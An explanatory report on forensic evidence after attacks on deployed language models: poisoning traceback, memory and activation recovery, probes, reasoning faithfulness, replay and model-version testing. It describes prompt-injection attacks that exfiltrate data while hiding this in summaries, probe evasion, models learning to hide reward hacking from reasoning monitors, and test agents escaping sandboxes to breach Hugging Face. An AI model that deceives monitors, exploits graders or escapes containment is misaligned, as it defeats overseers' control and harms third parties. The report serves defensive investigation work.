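| Upload and change records | They connect a document to an account, a time and a source |

If the dataset is a list of web addresses, a hash proves only that the list hasn't changed, so the provider has to save the text it downloaded. For the 13-billion-parameter model in the poisoning experiment, that text would take up roughly a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

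The order of training affects how well a backdoor takes hold and how long it lasts. Souly and colleagues could study this because the developers of Pythia, an open family of language models, had published their code, checkpoints and the internal state of the training program. The researchers resumed training halfway through, using different mixtures of clean and poisoned text. An investigator with the same kinds of records could resume training from a checkpoint saved before the suspected documents were used, once with those documents and once without them. The researchers also found that further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor, so a later version of a model may no longer show the behaviour a client reported.

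Providers rarely save the gradients from training, according to Gao and colleagues, which rules out some traceback methods. But a provider that has kept both the model and the data can compute new gradients later, as Reddy and colleagues did.

A nightly snapshot of a retrieval store may miss the harmful document. If the contractor uploads it at nine in the morning and replaces it at five in the afternoon, neither night's copy will contain it. A store that keeps every version of a document, with the time of each change, would preserve it. The firm should also keep the version of the search program it was using, since a newer one may rank the documents differently and never retrieve the harmful one.

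### From the document to the person

A successful traceback identifies the poisoned data, but investigators still have to find out how it got into the system. Shan and colleagues say that investigators can assign blame only with reliable records of where the data came from, and that a person should confirm the finding before anyone acts on it. They also describe a "false flag" attack, in which an attacker engineers a model error so that the traceback points to an innocent supplier. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that false reports of bad code could cause similar errors in CodeTracer.

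In federated learning, several organisations, such as hospitals, train a shared model by sending weight updates instead of their data. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia et al.) describes a method that starts from a misclassified input and identifies the participants who sent poisoned updates. A participant identified this way may still be a victim, because an intruder could have used its computers.

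Public code is harder to trace to a person. Git, the usual program for tracking changes to code, records an author's name with each change, but anyone can type in someone else's name. The hosting site's login records are better evidence, and a digital signature on the change is better still. Even then, an intruder may have stolen the password or the signing key.

Suppose the firm's upload records show that the harmful document came from the contractor's account on 2 March. The contractor may have written the hidden instructions, unknowingly copied them from another source, or lost control of the account. One of the firm's administrators could also have added them after the document arrived.

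The firm can narrow this down if the contractor also emailed the document. If the attachment's hash matches that of the stored document, the instructions were already in the file when the contractor's email account sent it, which largely clears the administrator. If the hashes differ and the attachment contains no hidden instructions, suspicion shifts to whoever could change the file between the email and the store. Either way, the firm would need login records, earlier drafts or testimony to show who wrote the instructions and whether that person meant to cause the transfer.

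## Memory contents, activations and written reasoning

While the advisory firm's assistant was processing the contractor's document, the machines running it held the document's text, the weights in use and every intermediate value that led to the transfer. Most of this disappears within seconds or minutes. An investigator may still be able to capture or recompute some of it, and the model may have written out its reasoning.

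### Main memory and accelerator memory

A server that runs a language model uses main memory, where ordinary software handles the text of each request, and accelerator memory, which holds the weights, the activations and the key-value cache. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) explains how the cache fills. The model first processes the whole prompt, then writes the answer one token at a time. Each token adds two lists of numbers, a key and a value, at every layer that uses earlier text, so the cache grows with both the prompt and the answer. In an example from *PackKV* (2025), a model with 7 billion weights needs 14 GB for the weights and 50 GB for the cache of a 100,000-token context.

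The cache can't be read as text, but *Shadow in the Cache* (2025) describes three attacks for reconstructing a user's input from the cache and the weights. The paper presents them as a privacy threat, but an investigator could try the same methods to recover a lost prompt. Some services move the cache to other memory or to storage, where it may be easier to copy.

How long the cache survives depends on how busy the server is. vLLM, a common program for running models, divides the cache into blocks of typically 16 tokens and reuses the free blocks that have gone unused the longest, according to *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026). An accelerator with room for 400,000 tokens that processes 10,000 new ones per second would overwrite most of the cache in about 40 seconds. The system prompt may last longer because many requests share it, and each use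 resets how long its blocks have gone unused. An investigator who arrives late may therefore find the operator's instructions but not the attacker's.

Data can also remain after a program ends. Graphics processors (GPUs), the most common accelerators, keep the previous job's data unless someone clears them, according to *HPC with Enhanced User Separation* (2024), so one computing centre runs a clearing script after every job. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024) lists several studies that recovered this data, but notes that patches have since closed many of the gaps. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) reports that some newer GPUs have a confidential mode that erases memory before reuse. These measures protect customers from one another but also destroy evidence. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call recovering accelerator memory with current tools "largely aspirational".

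### Text left in main memory

Main memory is a more promising source. Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026), in *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, put a unique random marker in each prompt, let the model answer and then searched the server program's memory for the marker. They found 13 or 14 readable copies of each marker. The software copies the text when it unpacks the request, adds the chat template or makes room for more text, and releases the old memory without erasing it.

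After 12 users had taken turns on the same server, its memory still held prompts from 11 of them. In another test, the researchers moved part of the model to a GPU, but copies remained in main memory after two more requests. They also found copies after ten seconds without activity. Once they stopped the server, they found none in the regions they searched. Restarting a misbehaving assistant, a natural first reaction, can therefore destroy the last copy of the injected text. The tests involved only a few requests, so they don't show how long copies would survive on a busy server.

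Satter, Salmon and colleagues (2026), in *With or Without Logs*, recovered tool calls from memory. Many agents contact their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard format for such messages. Their program searches a copy of a machine's memory for words that these messages contain, discards fragments that break the format, and matches each request to its response by their shared identifier. They tested it with two coding agents, Codex and GitHub Copilot, in six configurations with three prompts each. They recovered messages for all 18 prompts when they copied the memory after each configuration, but for only 12 when they ran both agents on one machine and copied its memory only at the end. A missing message is therefore weak evidence that no call took place. The protocol doesn't require time stamps, so the order of recovered calls can be uncertain.

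Copying memory is less reliable than copying a disk because the computer usually keeps running, so the first part of memory may change before the program copies the last. *A Comprehensive Quantification of Inconsistencies in Memory Dumps* (2025) cites research that found that, in at least 20% of memory images, the tables a computer uses to locate data contained contradictions. An operator who runs the assistant on a virtual machine can prevent changes during copying by pausing the machine first. A hash can then show that nobody altered the image. Because the capture can't be repeated later, the investigator should record the time, the tool and its settings.

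### Recovering a whole model

Some models exist in their current form only in memory. For example, a model in a car may keep learning after delivery, or a company may encrypt the model file on disk. Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues (2024), in *AI Psychiatry*, developed a method to recover such a model and run it again. The method needs an image of main memory and, if the model ran on a GPU, an image of the GPU's memory.

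1. The tool finds the running Python program in main memory and searches its list of objects for one with the structure of a neural network. This object gives the names, types and dimensions of the layers.
2. It looks for the weights of each layer. GPU memory contains long runs of numbers with no labels, so the tool uses addresses stored in main memory to find where each matrix begins. It rejects candidates with the wrong dimensions, broken addresses or signs that the program had already discarded them.
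3. It builds an empty model with the same layers on the investigator's computer and fills in the recovered weights.

The researchers tested the tool on four image classifiers and one text classifier, each in three versions of PyTorch and three of TensorFlow, another toolkit for building models. The tool recovered all 30 models, and each was exactly as accurate on test data as before. Recovery took one to 11 minutes for PyTorch models and almost six hours for the slowest TensorFlow model.

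In another test, the researchers captured the memory of two image classifiers every five minutes during training and introduced poisoned images in the fifth interval. The trigger had almost never worked before then. From that interval on, it worked about 98% of the time in one model and every time in the other, even after the researchers went back to clean images. A series of memory snapshots could therefore show when an attack took effect as well as what it did.

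The recovered weights also made it easier to find backdoors. In a simulated investigation of traffic-sign models, a test that used the weights identified the affected sign in every poisoned model, though it also flagged an unaffected class four times. A test that only queried the models found none of the backdoors.

These results are convincing for small models, but the largest model tested had 94.6 million weights, and Llama 3.1 8B has about 85 times as many. The researchers also copied GPU memory with a debugging feature that operators must normally switch on before the program starts, and few would do so on a live system.

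To run a model with custom layers, an investigator also needs the code for those layers, not just the weights. *Achieving Zen* (Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that recovers this code from memory, compares the model with a library of public ones, downloads the closest match and adds the recovered changes. The method identified the correct base model for all 21 models tested, including Llama 3, even with as much as 83.3% of the model customised. It assumes that nobody tampered with the memory image and that the hardware doesn't encrypt memory.

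For an ordinary language model whose weights stay fixed, copying the weights file is easier than taking a memory image. A memory image would mainly help investigators check whether the weights in use matched that file, since an attacker with access to the server could change the weights in memory and leave the file alone.

### Activations and their storage cost

A language model starts with a list of numbers for each token and updates it at each layer. These updated lists are called activations. They depend on the token and everything before it, so the activations at the end of the contractor's document reflect the hidden instructions as well as the client's question.

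Saving them takes a lot of space. Meta's model Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers that each produce a list of 8,192 numbers. At two bytes per number, one token requires

$$80 \times 8{,}192 \times 2 = 1{,}310{,}720 \text{ bytes},$$

or about 1.3 MB. A context of 10,000 tokens requires 13 GB, and a firm with 1,000 such calls a day would need 13 TB of new storage daily. Each layer also computes other intermediate values, which would add to the total. The table shows some cheaper alternatives.

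| What the operator saves | Size for 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| The tokens, as four-byte numbers | 40 KB |
| Activations from one layer | 164 MB |
| Key-value cache | 3.3 GB |
| Activations from all 80 layers | 13 GB |

An operator can usually save just the tokens and compute the activations later. The model makes random choices only when it picks the next token, after its layers have computed the activations. An investigator with the logged tokens can therefore run the prompt and answer through the same weights and obtain the activations for every token, apart from small rounding differences if the software or hardware has changed. The log should contain the tokens as well as the text, because the same text can sometimes be split into tokens in more than one way.

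Computing activations also requires the exact weights and the settings that affect the computation, such as the number format. The advisory firm has neither if it uses a provider's model, so it should ask the provider to keep that version. Computing activations from the saved file would miss any change an attacker made only in memory.

### What a probe can show

A probe is a small classifier that looks for a particular property in a model's activations. Researchers collect activations from examples with and without the property, such as documents with and without hidden instructions. They then choose a list of numbers $w$ and a constant $b$ so that the score

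$$s = w \cdot h + b$$

is high for activations $h$ from examples with the property and low for the others.

In *Get my drift?*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024) used probes to detect prompt injection. They recorded a model's activations after it processed the user's task and again after it processed an outside document, then gave the difference between the two recordings to a probe. The probe distinguished documents with injected instructions from clean ones almost perfectly, even for kinds of attack that were not in its training data. This could help an investigator find disguised instructions that a person would overlook.

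In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues tested another probe, meant to detect deception, on Llama 3.3 70B. They set its threshold so that it flagged 1% of ordinary chat answers, and it caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive answers in their tests. At a 1% rate, an investigator who checks 200 calls from one afternoon could expect about two false alarms, few enough to examine by hand. But the rate may be different for financial advice, so an expert should first measure it on the firm's own clean conversations.

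Probes can also respond to some backdoors. Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) reports that probes detected almost perfectly when backdoored models were about to misbehave. The researchers had planted these backdoors themselves and left open whether the method would work on harmful behaviour that arose in other ways.

An attacker who knows about a probe may be able to evade it. In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024), Bailey, Serrano and colleagues used a model's weights to design prompts that hid harmful requests from a probe. The probe's detection rate fell from 100% to 0%, while the prompts still got past the model's safety training 90% of the time. A low probe score doesn't rule out an attack, especially if the attacker could download the model.

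A high probe score doesn't prove what caused an action either, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun treat probe results only as indicators. The assistant's activations might show that it had recognised the contractor's instructions, even if it made the transfer because of a genuine request. An investigator with the weights can test for a causal link by removing the part of the activations that the probe responds to and checking whether the model still requests the transfer. Removing other parts of the same size should have much less effect. If it doesn't, the first removal may simply have disrupted the model.

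### Turning activations into text

A probe detects only what it was trained to detect. Newer methods give the activations to a second language model, which describes them in words or answers questions about them. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained such a model, and it could recover facts and harmful tendencies that fine-tuning had added to another model, even though they didn't appear in the input text. An investigator could ask this kind of model whether the assistant was following an instruction from a document, and which one.

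The second model's answer may be fluent but wrong. Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, found that some of these methods could do well on standard tests without access to the other model's activations. The descriptions often reflected the second model's existing knowledge. An investigator should ask the same questions using activations from a harmless call. If the second model again describes an instruction to move money, its first answer should not be relied on as evidence.

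The error rate of these descriptions depends on the model, the question and the kind of attack, so there is no general figure. A probe for one property is easier to test because an expert can count its mistakes on labelled examples. A description can mix true and false details, which an expert would have to check one by one.

If a provider used such descriptions to monitor its live system, an investigator could learn from an alert which calls to preserve before the provider deleted them. But the alert would be weak evidence in court without records of how the monitor worked at the time and how often it was wrong.

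### What written reasoning leaves out

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text may leave out something that influenced the answer, just as an explanation given afterwards may. Some providers return only a summary of the reasoning, so the investigator should find out whether the log contains the summary or the full text.

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When a model changed its answer to match the hint, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. When the hint was presented as coming from unauthorised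 access to a computer system, Claude mentioned it 41% of the time and R1 only 19%.

They also trained models in six settings where a flaw in the grading let them earn a high score with a wrong answer. The models learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of questions, but in five of the settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

If these results applied to the advice assistant, an investigator could infer very little from its failure to mention a document. Suppose other evidence makes it 50% likely that the document influenced the assistant. If the assistant mentions such an influence 25% of the time when it is real and never invents one, finding no mention lowers the probability only to about 43%.

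Written reasoning is more informative when a model needs it to complete the task. METR, a research group that tests AI models, repeated the hint experiment in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) with hints that were too complicated to use without working through them. The models almost always wrote out how they used the hint. Following an instruction to find a file, convert its contents and send them somewhere is closer to this kind of task than using a hint about a multiple-choice answer.

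OpenAI's tests of newer models, including GPT-5, support this more favourable view. In *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), Guan, Wang and colleagues found that another model could detect misbehaviour much better from the reasoning than from the actions and answers alone. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor, though detection remained imperfect.

### A stolen file and a harmless summary

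Satter and colleagues also staged an attack that shows how important it can be to save a model's written reasoning. They modified a weather service so that its fourth reply contained hidden instructions. These told a coding agent to find a configuration file and send its contents to the service, disguised as another weather request. The attack succeeded with two of the four models tested, Composer 1 and Gemini 3 Flash.

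In the successful attacks, the model acknowledged the injected instructions in its reasoning, even though they told it to leave out any "thinking-related response". Its final summary covered only the weather. The user could see that the agent had read a file and made a slightly unusual second request, but had to expand collapsed sections to see the reasoning. A firm that saved only the final answers would have lost the clearest description of the attack. The tool calls would still prove that the file's contents left the computer.

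### A lead, not proof of cause

These experiments support saving the reasoning and searching it early. If the reasoning names a document, the investigator can check that document for the instruction and test whether the transfer depends on it. The conclusion would then rest on the document and the test, so it would hold even if the model's account turned out to be unreliable.

A model's written reasoning is much weaker evidence when nothing else confirms it. The model might write that a client had approved a transfer when the conversation contains no such approval. An attacker could also tell the model what reasons to give. Sardianos and colleagues therefore describe a model's stated reasons as "artifacts requiring explanation, not testimony", and keep them in the record but give them no weight as evidence of cause.

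Training can make a model's written reasoning less reliable as evidence. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that cheated on coding tasks. A second model that read the first one's reasoning caught 95% of the cheating, while one that saw only its actions caught 60%. When the researchers penalised the model for writing about cheating, it learned to cheat without mentioning it. An investigator should therefore ask the provider whether it trained the model to keep certain things out of its reasoning.

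### Use by courts and regulators

No court or regulator appears to have based a decision about an attacked model on its activations, a probe or a text description of its internal state. The closest well-known precedent is the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation of the 2018 crash of Uber's self-driving test car. Using logged intermediate results from the car's perception system, investigators found that the system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing its classification between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object.

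Uber's engineers had defined what these labels meant, so investigators could read them directly. Activations have no such labels, so an expert would have to justify the probe or second model used to interpret them. In a US federal court, the expert's testimony would have to satisfy Rule 702, partly by showing that the method works on the model and the kind of attack in the case.

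## Rerunning the attack on a preserved system

An investigator who suspects that a document caused a harmful action can run the recorded inputs again on a preserved or rebuilt system. This is called a replay. If the behaviour returns with the document and disappears without it, the document can cause that behaviour. But a language model may answer differently even when the inputs and the system are unchanged.

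### Why the same input can give different answers

For each token of its answer, the model computes a score $z_i$ for every candidate $i$. The software turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

$T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. If two candidates have scores of 2 and 1, the higher-scoring one has a 73% chance of being chosen at a temperature of 1 and an 88% chance at 0.5. At temperature zero, the software always takes the highest score. At higher temperatures, it chooses using pseudo-random numbers that it generates from a starting value called the seed. The same seed leads to the same choices if the scores are also the same.

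The scores can vary because chips round their results, so a total can depend on the order in which they add the numbers. Suppose a chip keeps three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100 after rounding, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If the chip adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101.

Other customers' requests can change the order of addition, because a server processes several requests together in a batch. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains how batch size affects the arithmetic. With one request, the chip may split a sum between two processors and compute $(a+b)+(c+d)$. With four requests, both processors are already busy, so each computes a whole sum in sequence, $a+b+c+d$.

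The resulting differences are tiny and change the answer only when two candidate tokens have almost equal scores. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through Llama 3.1 8B one at a time, then repeated them in changing batches. The two answers to a request often matched for hundreds of tokens, but they soon diverged after the first difference because the model bases each token on the ones before it.

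The system may also have changed between the attack and the replay. A retrieval store may return different documents, or the provider may have updated the model. OpenAI regularly replaces the model behind the name "chat-latest", most recently on 24 November 2026 according to its *Changelog*. Requests to the same model name can also reach differently configured servers. In 2025, infrastructure faults at Anthropic degraded 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak and went undetected for weeks, as Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) note in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*.

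### One thousand runs at temperature zero

In September 2025, Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published an experiment on this problem in *Connectionism*, the company's research blog. They sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers, a result that Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) cite in *DiFR*. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

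The Thinking Machines team found that the answers varied mainly because the batch size changed. Engineers had often blamed the unpredictable order in which a chip's processors finish their work. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the team rewrote the affected operations so that the chip adds numbers in the same order for every batch size, and all 1,000 answers then came out identical.

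The fix makes the model slower because the chip can no longer use the fastest method for each batch. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025) reports that the original slowdown was 61.5% and that LMSYS reduced it to about 34% in SGLang, a program for running models. In LMSYS's tests, one prompt produced up to 18 different outputs in 50 ordinary trials and only one in the new mode. The slowdown can still be large on a busy server. Gond and colleagues found that if just one of 11 simultaneous requests needed a repeatable answer, SGLang's total output fell by 56%, since the whole batch had to use the slower method.

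Faster methods appeared in 2026. Gond and colleagues' system generates text at full speed, then, for requests that need it, rechecks the text in fixed-size blocks. CoRun processes each prompt alone and pads later batches with dummy entries to keep their size constant. Zhao and colleagues measured 15% to 324% more output than with the Thinking Machines approach. They guarantee identical answers only on the same hardware and software, with the model split across chips in the same way.

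A repeatable mode is only partly useful to an investigator if the live system did not use it. The reruns will match one another, but they may all differ from the original answer, which depended on a batch size that nobody recorded. The advisory firm would have had to use such a mode on the day of the attack. With selective methods, it could use the mode only for requests that may lead to a payment.

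### What a faithful replay needs

Sardianos and colleagues propose saving a "determinism capsule" with each run, containing the seed, the sampling settings, the hashes of the model version and every tool response. An investigator needs a few more records to rebuild the advice assistant.

| Record | Why the replay needs it |
|---|---|
| Hashes of the model files, including the chat template and any adapter | One model name can cover several versions |
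| Sampling settings | Temperature, limits on which tokens the model may choose, and maximum length all affect the answer |
| Seed | It fixes the random choices |
| Full context window, preferably as tokens | The client's question alone leaves out the system prompt and the retrieved text |
| Tool responses | A live search or account balance may have changed |
| Software versions, chip type and number of chips | They affect the order of the arithmetic |
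| Retrieval store, search program and its settings | The investigator needs them to repeat the search as well as the answer |

Sealed logs can show that nobody edited the records later. If the model existed only in a server's memory, the investigator may have to recover it from a memory image before rerunning the attack.

An investigator can start the replay from the logged context window or from the client's question. Starting from the context window tests how the model responds to that text. Starting from the question also tests whether the search program would have found the document, but requires the old retrieval store.

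During the replay, recorded responses replace the real tools. This works only while the assistant makes the same calls as before. If it requests a different account balance, no recorded response exists. The investigator can then stop the run or supply a simulated response, and should report how often each happened. The run can end when the assistant requests the unauthorised transfer, because that request is the behaviour under investigation.

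### Reporting a replay that is not exact

If the provider has preserved the model and the firm has the full context, but nobody saved the seed or the batch size, the investigator can't replay the attack exactly. Instead, the investigator repeats the request many times and reports how often the behaviour occurs. In a hypothetical test, the assistant gives the harmful advice in 42 of 100 runs with the suspect document and 3 of 100 without it.

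The difference is 39 percentage points. With $p_1 = 0.42$, $p_2 = 0.03$ and $n = 100$ runs in each group, an approximate 95% interval is

$$p_1 - p_2 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}} = 0.39 \pm 0.10,$$

or about 29 to 49 points. Chance is therefore a very poor explanation for the difference.

The interval covers only random variation between runs, so it would not reveal a wrong system prompt or biased judging. Before starting, the investigator should write down what counts as harmful advice and how many runs there will be. Someone who doesn't know which group each answer came from should judge the answers. Each run also needs its own seed, because runs with the same seed in a repeatable mode give the same result and count as only one observation.

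Removing the whole document also removes its harmless content and shortens the context. A third group of runs, with only the hidden instructions removed from the document, would show whether those instructions cause the difference.

A careful report might read: "We rebuilt the system with the preserved model and the logged context, but used new seeds and different hardware. Adding the document raised the rate of harmful advice from 3% to 42%." The report should include all 200 transcripts, even those from any failed runs, so that the other side can check the count.

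Rerunning the attack shows what the document can do in the rebuilt system. To connect the document to the advice a particular client received, the investigator needs evidence from the original event. The most important evidence is a log showing that this version of the document was in the context window for the call that produced the advice. A hash or the saved text can establish the version. Distinctive details that appear in both the document and the logged answer, such as an odd product description, also help.

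The assistant gave three harmful answers without the document, so something else can cause this advice. The investigator should therefore test the other suspected causes the same way, for example by restoring an earlier system prompt or model version.

### When the behaviour never returns

If the harmful advice appears in none of 100 runs with the document, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3%, by the same $3/n$ rule that applies to false alarms. This is strong evidence that the document does not usually cause the advice, but the test could easily miss rare behaviour. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no harmful advice is $(1-p)^{100}$, which is 37% for a rate of 1% and 90% for 0.1%.

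Even a rate of 0.1% can matter. In 10,000 similar conversations, it would produce about ten cases of harmful advice, and the investigation may have begun because one of those ten clients complained. Lowering the upper limit on the rate to 0.1% would take about 3,000 runs with no harmful advice.

More runs don't help if the rebuilt system lacks something the attack depended on. The original model may have had a backdoor that the provider has since removed, or the assistant's memory may have contained a second instruction. The investigator can look for such gaps by replaying several harmless calls from the same afternoon. If those answers also differ systematically from the logged ones, the rebuild is probably wrong. Sardianos and colleagues say a report should state only that no cause was found within the limits of the search, and should never treat this as exoneration.

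### Testing whether an interface still serves the same model

A regulator without a copy of the model can send the recorded prompts only to the provider's current interface. If that interface now runs a different model, the result provides little evidence about the attack. Several tests can detect such a change by comparing the interface's current behaviour with a reference.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a test that compares two sets of answers. An auditor sends the same prompts to the interface and to a trusted copy, or uses answers saved from the interface earlier. The test measures whether answers within each set resemble one another more than they resemble answers in the other set. The auditor then shuffles the answers between the sets many times to estimate how large a difference chance alone would produce.

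With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test detected a typical change, such as rounding the weights or adding a watermark, 77.4% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. It detected nearly every complete replacement by another model, but only about three quarters of swaps between some closely related Llama models. In the summer of 2024, it flagged the Llama models offered by 11 of 31 commercial services as different from Meta's published weights.

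A later paper, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), found that the test detected rounded weights in smaller models less than 20% of the time, often barely more than its false-alarm rate. Running the same model with different software could also make its answers look different, so an alarm doesn't prove that the provider changed the weights.

Some interfaces return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigned to the most likely tokens. To detect changes to a model, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, repeatedly send the prompt "x", request a single token each time, and average out the noise. Their test gave an altered model a higher score than an unaltered one 91.5% of the time, compared with 67% for model equality testing. Hourly monitoring would cost about $0.14 a year at the prices they used.

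Over more than four months, they found 37 suspected changes on 189 services. They asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two replied that they couldn't share details, and the other two didn't reply. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware or software. Only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities.

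B3IT, a follow-up method from 2026, needs only the model's answers. It looks for short prompts on which two tokens are almost tied for first place at temperature zero. A tiny change to the model can break the tie, so that a token that used to appear in some answers no longer does. With five such prompts and three answers to each, B3IT scored altered models higher than unaltered ones 90% of the time, compared with 61% for the best earlier text-only method at a similar cost. Over 23 days, B3IT found lasting changes on eight of 53 services. The provider's announcement confirmed one of these changes, in which requests naming an old Mistral model had begun going to a different model.

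B3IT has to find new prompts after a change. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes an alternative that uses one fixed set of prompts for every service. A test called LLMmap identifies which known model is answering. It can distinguish 42 versions with over 95% accuracy after eight questions, according to *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026). This kind of test is less useful for detecting an unannounced update when the model's name stays the same.

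A gateway may also divert only some requests to a cheaper model. If it diverts a share $\epsilon$ of them, and each diverted answer reveals the substitution with probability $q$, the number of questions needed to catch at least one with probability $1-\delta$ is about

$$m = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon q}.$$

This formula comes from *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026). If the gateway diverts 10% of requests and 40% of the diverted answers are revealing, the auditor needs about 75 questions for a 95% chance of detection. In the study, $q$ for rounded weights depended heavily on the questions and the model, so the auditor has to measure it first.

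All these tests measure the interface only at the time the auditor uses it. A regulator who starts testing on 20 April may be able to show that the model has not noticeably changed since that day, but cannot show which model answered on 3 March. The firm could easily have avoided this problem by saving a reference when it first deployed the assistant and repeating the test every day.

### Checking the original answer

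Token-DiFR, the main method that Karvonen and colleagues propose, can test the logged answer itself. It needs a trusted copy of the model and, unless the temperature was zero, the seed. The investigator feeds the logged context and answer through the model and calculates which token it should have chosen at each position. Many programs choose tokens by adding a random number $g_i$, generated from the seed, to each score and taking the highest total. If the logged token is $t$, the mismatch at that position is

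$$d = \max_i (z_i + T g_i) - (z_t + T g_t).$$

Suppose the temperature is 1, tokens A and B have scores of 2.0 and 1.5, and the seed gives them random numbers of 0.1 and 0.9. The totals are 2.1 and 2.4, so the software should have chosen B. If the log contains B, the mismatch is 0, and if it contains A, the mismatch is 0.3. With only ordinary rounding differences, more than 98% of tokens usually agree exactly. A changed model produces more mismatches, and they are larger.

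In tests on three models, the method distinguished a copy with weights rounded to four bits from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens, about the length of one substantial answer. Subtler changes, such as a compressed key-value cache, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. When the test ran on different chips from the original, the smallest changes to one of the models became hard to detect. The method should also detect invented sentences inserted into a log, because the seed leaves the model so few possible choices.

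The firm can run this check alone if the model's weights are downloadable. If the model is proprietary, the provider or an auditor with access to its weights has to run it, and the provider must have kept the right version. OpenAI announced on 2 June 2026 that it would remove older image models from its interface on 1 December (OpenAI, *Deprecations*). Six months may be enough time to finish a replay, but the few weeks left after a client's complaint in November would not be.

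### Version attestation

The provider could make much of this testing unnecessary by certifying which version of the model produced each answer. It would sign a statement containing the time and the hashes of the model, settings, input and output. A customer could store the statement without learning anything about the weights, and a court-appointed expert could later compare the model's hash with that of the preserved file.

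Providers offer something much weaker today. OpenAI has documented a label called "system_fingerprint", which changes when it updates its server configuration or the customer changes the request. If the label, seed and settings all match, outputs should "mostly be identical". Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models, warns that answers still commonly vary. In *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, customers report that OpenAI has marked the seed setting as outdated in one interface and left it out of the newer one. The label can help date a change, but it contains no hash of the weights, and customers must rely on the provider's account of what it means.

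The signed statement could still be false from the start. Secure hardware would reduce this risk. A secure chip hashes the software it loads and signs the result with a key that the chip's manufacturer installed, and the software can then hash the model. The customer then has to trust the manufacturer and the published software instead of the provider. Apple has used a related scheme for its own AI servers since 2024. A user's device sends data only to servers that prove they are running publicly listed software, but the scheme doesn't give the user a signed record of each answer.

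Mathematical proofs could remove the need to trust either company, but they are far too slow for everyday use. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes 803 seconds to prove the computation of one token by a model with 13 billion weights, plus 986 seconds of preparation. At that rate, proving an answer of 2,000 tokens would take about 41 days.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun list version attestation among the field's open problems, and no common standard requires providers to supply it. Until one does, a firm can ask for it in its contract, and also ask the provider to keep each attested version for a fixed period. Retention matters because a signed hash can identify a model but cannot be used to rerun it once the weights are deleted.

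## What was secured after real attacks

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The agents attacked the platform rather than a model, but the investigators faced the same problems with logs, copies and attribution as they would after an attack on a model. The case is unusually well documented because both companies published their findings and outsiders reviewed some of them.

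### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, and had switched off some safeguards for the test. The models ran as agents in sandboxes, isolated environments meant to keep them off the internet. Many agents looked for the answers elsewhere instead of solving the tasks. They escaped the sandboxes through Artifactory, a program that supplied them with software packages, and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

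Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to an autonomous agent system but could not name the model. The company published a full timeline on 27 July, and noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the number of actions recovered for each day.

| July | Actions | Main activity |
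|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3,779 | Escaping the sandbox and setting up remote control |
| 10 | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| 11 | 7,677 | Moving through server clusters and networks |
| 12 | 3,892 | Reaching the internal network and source code |
| 13 | 1,130 | Copying data out, keeping access and cleaning up |

Hugging Face recovered these roughly 17,600 actions from logs on a third party's sandbox, which the agents had taken over and used as a base. Hugging Face's best record of the attack was therefore on a machine it didn't own. Sandboxes are often temporary, so it could have lost much of this evidence to a delay.

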